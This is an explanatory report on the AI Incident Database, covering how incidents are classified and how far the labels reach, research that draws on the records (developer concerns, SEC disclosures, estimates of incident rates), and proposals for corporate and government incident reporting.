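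For the Dutch algorithm, an annotator could mark fraud detection as a known goal. The technology is less certain, because CSET's note describes the model only as a self-learning black box, and many methods fit that description. Distributional bias, one of GMF's common failure labels, might explain why the algorithm penalised people with a second nationality. But the bias could have come from the training data or from a choice by officials, so an annotator without access to the system would be safer marking it "potential".

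Neither taxonomy suits every incident. GMF is of little use when somebody uses a working deepfake tool to deceive people, because the technology did not fail. CSET's definition of harm is narrower than the database's. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, annotators placed 82 incidents in the information and communication sector, but 59 of them met CSET's definition of AI harm.

### Coverage, disagreement and new taxonomies

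CSET's first taxonomy covered every incident in the database at its launch, when the archive was small and the labeling was easier to keep up with (McGregor, 2021, *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*). By 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted only 214 of more than 750 incidents with labels from CSET's newer harm taxonomy and 188 with GMF labels, roughly a quarter in each case.

The shares are almost certainly lower now. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Even if all of those labels are in the database, they cover about a sixth of an archive whose numbers have passed 1,800. The GMF page gives counts for individual labels but no current total. If GMF labels still cover 188 incidents, that is about a tenth of the archive.

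Human annotators would struggle to catch up. CSET took two years to label nearly 300 incidents, while the database added 279 in only part of 2025, according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. CSET's categories are still used elsewhere, though. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* took ten of its 13 harm categories from them.

The work was slow partly because of the checking. Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently, other annotators reviewed their work, and CSET then checked a random selection before publication. Annotators still disagreed, so CSET revised its definitions and added simple questions, such as whether an incident involved physical objects, to focus them on the same details. Paeth and colleagues found that this reduced the disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

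Intangible harm was especially difficult to classify, because annotators often could not tell whether it had happened or only might have. Paeth and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed, so researchers should be careful about drawing conclusions from small differences between CSET's categories.

The Collaborative has also become more selective about new taxonomies than the original design required. Under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (30 May 2025), it assesses each proposal for relevance, scientific rigour, practicality, neutrality, maintenance, licensing and compatibility with other systems. Categories should not blame the parties involved or have a political or ideological bias. Neutrality could be hard to judge in a taxonomy of discrimination or surveillance, because people disagree about which descriptions are neutral.

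The policy also favours organisations that will keep classifying new incidents, and taxonomies that already cover all the relevant ones. CSET's harm taxonomy would meet neither criterion well if it were proposed today. Automated classification makes both easier to meet. By July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page showed machine-generated labels for 988 incidents, more than three times as many as CSET's annotators had completed.

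## What have researchers, companies and governments done with the database?

The machine-generated labels come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Simon Mylius started the work as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, presented it as a proof of concept. A language model reads the raw reports on each incident and labels it by type of risk, cause and severity. It also assigns the risk level that the EU's AI Act would give the system. By May 2026 the tracker covered 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?*

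About half of the incidents were intentional, and 2% happened before deployment, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident Overview*. About 5% involved uses that the AI Act would prohibit. The tracker's *Incident Timeline* shows fraud and scams making up a larger share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

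Over the same years, the share of incidents caused by incapable or unreliable systems fell. This doesn't necessarily mean that the systems improved. If scams triple while the number of car crashes stays the same, crashes become a smaller share of the total even if cars are no safer.

The labels are also hard to check. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* page reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and advises readers to treat trends as indicative. However, the pilot study in *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used only ten incidents. Even if the model had matched the experts on all ten, its true error rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The team planned a larger study.

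### What developers worry about

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues used the records to check whether developers worry about the failures that actually happen. They studied people who build software on pre-trained models, which somebody else has trained on large datasets. After interviewing 16 developers and surveying another 86, they labelled all 874 incidents that the database held on 13 January 2025 with the concerns raised in the interviews. An incident could have more than one label.

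| Concern | Average importance to developers (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problems in the data used to adapt a model | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in the original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Poor data management | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Poor reliability or robustness | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
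| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The developers gave their highest ratings to some of the rarest causes in the archive. Gao and colleagues concluded that developers pay too little attention to misuse. That may be right, but the highest and lowest ratings differ by only 0.35 points, so the developers considered everything on the list important.

The incident shares also depend on what outsiders can see. A journalist can report that a car ran a red light but will rarely learn that a flaw in its training data was the cause. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that such failures are under-reported. The incidents and the survey also covered different mixes of systems, with computer vision featuring in 43% of the incidents but 15% of the projects that respondents described. Some of the apparent gap could therefore come from comparing people's worries about one kind of system, such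 as chatbots, with the failures of another, such as self-driving cars.

An earlier study, *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023), tested whether the records could change what future developers care about. In class, 36 students at Carnegie Mellon University explored the database, and two-thirds of those who answered said this made them more motivated to take their AI ethics course. The study had no control group, and two of the researchers taught the course.

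### What companies tell investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compares AI incidents with what companies had told their investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers wanted to know whether the companies' filings ever mention harm to other people.

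Allmendinger and colleagues began with 9,001 incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports about the same event, supplied 6,129. The other 2,872 came from the AIID and a similar public repository called AIAAIC. They do not give a separate figure for the AIID, but it supplied at most 32% of the total.

Of these incidents, 1,901 involved a company with suitable SEC filings from before and after the event. Language models sorted the incidents and the passages about AI in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues counted an incident as disclosed if the company's next regular filing mentioned the incident's type of risk, or if the company reported the incident itself.

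For example, in November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that its AI might produce "harmful content", so the Gemini incident counted as disclosed. No filing mentioned the kind of harm that the Turkish outlets suffered.

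For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk before or after the event. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false chatbot answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

The matching was generous to the companies. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of Bing Chat inventing things in long conversations. A stricter test would find more incidents undisclosed, while the undisclosed share would have been 26% if a mention of any AI harm had counted. The undisclosed share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although the filings still left out nearly all the harms to society.

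Allmendinger and colleagues do not accuse the companies of breaking the law, since a harm can be serious for the people it affects and still be too small to matter to Alphabet's investors. Their study is a good use of incident records because a researcher can look up a known event and check whether the company warned anyone, even if many other events are missing from the archive.

### Why incident counts are not accident rates

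Judging whether AI is becoming safer requires a more complete archive. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the database. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 of its incidents, found that almost all the reports were in English. One prolific contributor told the researchers that the search for more articles on an incident ended when further articles added nothing new or time ran out.

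The database also lacks a measure of exposure, meaning how much people used the systems and so how many chances there were for something to go wrong. Road safety statistics, by contrast, can compare deaths with miles driven.

A hypothetical chatbot handles 10 million conversations in its first year, and the database records 100 incidents, or 10 per million conversations. In the second year, recorded incidents double to 200 but use quadruples to 40 million conversations, so the rate halves to 5 per million.

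Even the halved rate could be misleading. Suppose journalists covered one in ten of the chatbot's failures in the first year but only one in twenty in the second, because such failures were no longer news. The true number of incidents would then have risen from 1,000 to 4,000, and the true rate would have stayed at 100 per million.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how the rate was changing. They wanted an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven, so that insurers could judge whether the technology was becoming more reliable. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and McGregor is one of the many co-authors.

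They built one index for incidents and another for use, both starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averaged four series:

- incidents in the AIID that involved generative or other advanced AI
- OpenAI's figures on content moderation and reports of child exploitation
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and reports of child exploitation
- lawsuits about generative or other advanced AI

The index of use combined the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models processed, and business spending on access to models. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.77 and the index of use to 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

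Trout and colleagues tested this by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the one version where it didn't fall, they had left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, and they blamed the result partly on missing data for 2023. But this test cannot detect a bias that most of the series share. If newspapers, companies and courts all dealt with a smaller fraction of incidents as AI became routine, the ratio would fall in nearly every version even if the technology had not improved.

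They acknowledged other weaknesses. Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. The incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies prevented, and companies that invest more in detection find more misuse. Newer models process far more text to answer the same question, which inflates one of the measures of use. The ratio also counts a wrongful death and an invented refund policy equally, although Trout and colleagues thought the worst incidents were becoming more severe.

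The comparison that relied on the AIID alone showed an even larger fall. Its incidents involving generative or other advanced AI roughly doubled, while business spending on access to models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of incidents to spending fell to 8.7% of its 2023 level. Under-reporting alone could explain this only if the share of incidents recorded in the database had fallen to about one-eleventh of its 2023 level. That seems too large a drop for two years, so business use of AI has probably become somewhat safer per dollar. But business spending is a poor measure of how often people use free tools to make deepfakes, which are a large part of the archive.

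### The OECD's definitions and reporting framework

McGregor also claims that the database has influenced international policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a common reporting framework for AI incidents, and McGregor wrote in June 2026 that it rests "on foundations that we helped lay". He added that the framework led two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, to begin work on incident standards.

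He belongs to the OECD's network of AI experts and has written for the organisation with Kathrin Grosse about incident reporting. Some influence is therefore likely, but his roles do not establish which parts of the framework came from the database.

The OECD's definition of an incident differs from the database's. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, the OECD counts an event as an incident only if AI contributed, even indirectly, to actual harm, and as a hazard if harm was merely plausible. A near harm counts as an incident in the AIID but would seem to be a hazard under the OECD's wording. The OECD also has its own monitor, which supplied more than twice as many incidents to the study of SEC filings as the AIID and AIAAIC together.

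### Why companies keep their records private

The database has had much less success getting companies to contribute. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from the developer or deployer. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. Most of the rest were comments to journalists, often blaming somebody else, or reactions from victims and politicians.

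Even the five contained little that another engineer could use. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016, the company published the blog post *Learning from Tay's introduction*. Richards and colleagues found no explanation in this post or the other official responses of what the company had learned or what it would do differently.

McGregor's explanation is that written records of harm can be used against a company in court. A person who sues for damages must show that a harm occurred, and the defendant may have to hand over internal documents before the trial. An honest engineering report on what went wrong could help prove the person's case. The risk seemed to be growing when he wrote. In March 2026 a jury had found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending.

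Companies collect complaints, bug reports and other records that serve some of the same purposes. McGregor advises them to go further and have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would do little for anyone outside the company, because the lawyers would have good reason to keep the original records private.

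US securities law gives companies a similar reason to say little, because a short general warning is often safer than a detailed one. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened may be misleading investors.

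Reputation is probably another reason, besides fear of lawsuits. A company that published every failure while its competitors stayed silent would look worse than they did.

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on moderation, banned accounts and child exploitation are only a partial exception. They are totals, so they are little use to a person suing over one incident, and an engineer elsewhere cannot learn from them what went wrong. They also include misuse that the companies stopped, which makes the companies look better than a failure would.

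Even the totals are hard to compare from year to year, because the companies may change how they detect and report misuse, as Trout and colleagues pointed out. A shared system would need reports on individual cases, including those that companies would rather keep private.

### Proposals for government reporting

McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents. Governments already have decades of experience collecting software vulnerabilities, and companies generally accept that sharing them helps everyone. Collecting evidence of harm is politically harder because it can increase the liability of powerful companies. He argues that once a government has the staff and systems for security incidents, it can try to expand to other kinds of incidents.

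This advice is realistic, but a government that followed it would at first leave out much of what the AIID was built to record. Nobody attacked Facebook's translation software before the "good morning" arrest, and in the Dutch benefits scandal the authority was using an algorithm it had chosen itself. If the expansion never happened, such cases would still depend on journalists to report them.

A bill in the US House of Representatives would cover somewhat more than security. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. The programme would support a national database, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting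 and Security Enhancement Act*.

A substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 20 June, would have NIST bring together companies, academics and civil society groups to agree on definitions of terms such as "accident" and "failure". McGregor welcomed the bill but, understandably given his experience with PAI's members, expected agreement on definitions and thresholds to be politically difficult.

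Two years earlier, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) had proposed a voluntary national reporting hub, probably at NIST, where AI companies and whistleblowers could tell the government about dangerous capabilities and security weaknesses. Any voluntary system has the weakness that a company worried about lawsuits can decline to take part.

Other proposals would make some reports compulsory. A week after H.R. 9333, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). According to PYMNTS, a business news site, the bill covers reports of high-risk incidents to the federal government. A separate proposal would create a reporting programme within the Defense Department, according to Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DoD*. In 2024, Noam Kolt, GovAI's Markus Anderljung and others proposed that developers of the most advanced AI report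 safety-critical information, including incidents, to the government.

Compulsory reports might not reach the AIID. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Allmendinger and colleagues consider this a serious gap because publicity can itself change behaviour. They cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

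They also disagree with McGregor, who thinks liability discourages companies from writing down harms. They found that companies disclose risks mainly when somebody can make them pay, and recommend that public authorities use fines to push companies to disclose. Both views could be right because they concern different documents. A general warning to investors can protect a company in court, while a detailed report of one incident can be used against it. More liability might therefore produce longer lists of risks in SEC filings but fewer honest accounts of what went wrong.

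Trout and colleagues recommend a combination that could reduce this problem. The government would require companies to disclose severe incidents, while NIST would run a voluntary, anonymised database for the rest, modelled on NASA's system for aviation. Companies could not hide the worst cases, and engineers could report smaller ones with less fear of creating evidence against their employer. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because many pilots fly the same model of aircraft, while a detailed description of an AI failure might point to only one company.
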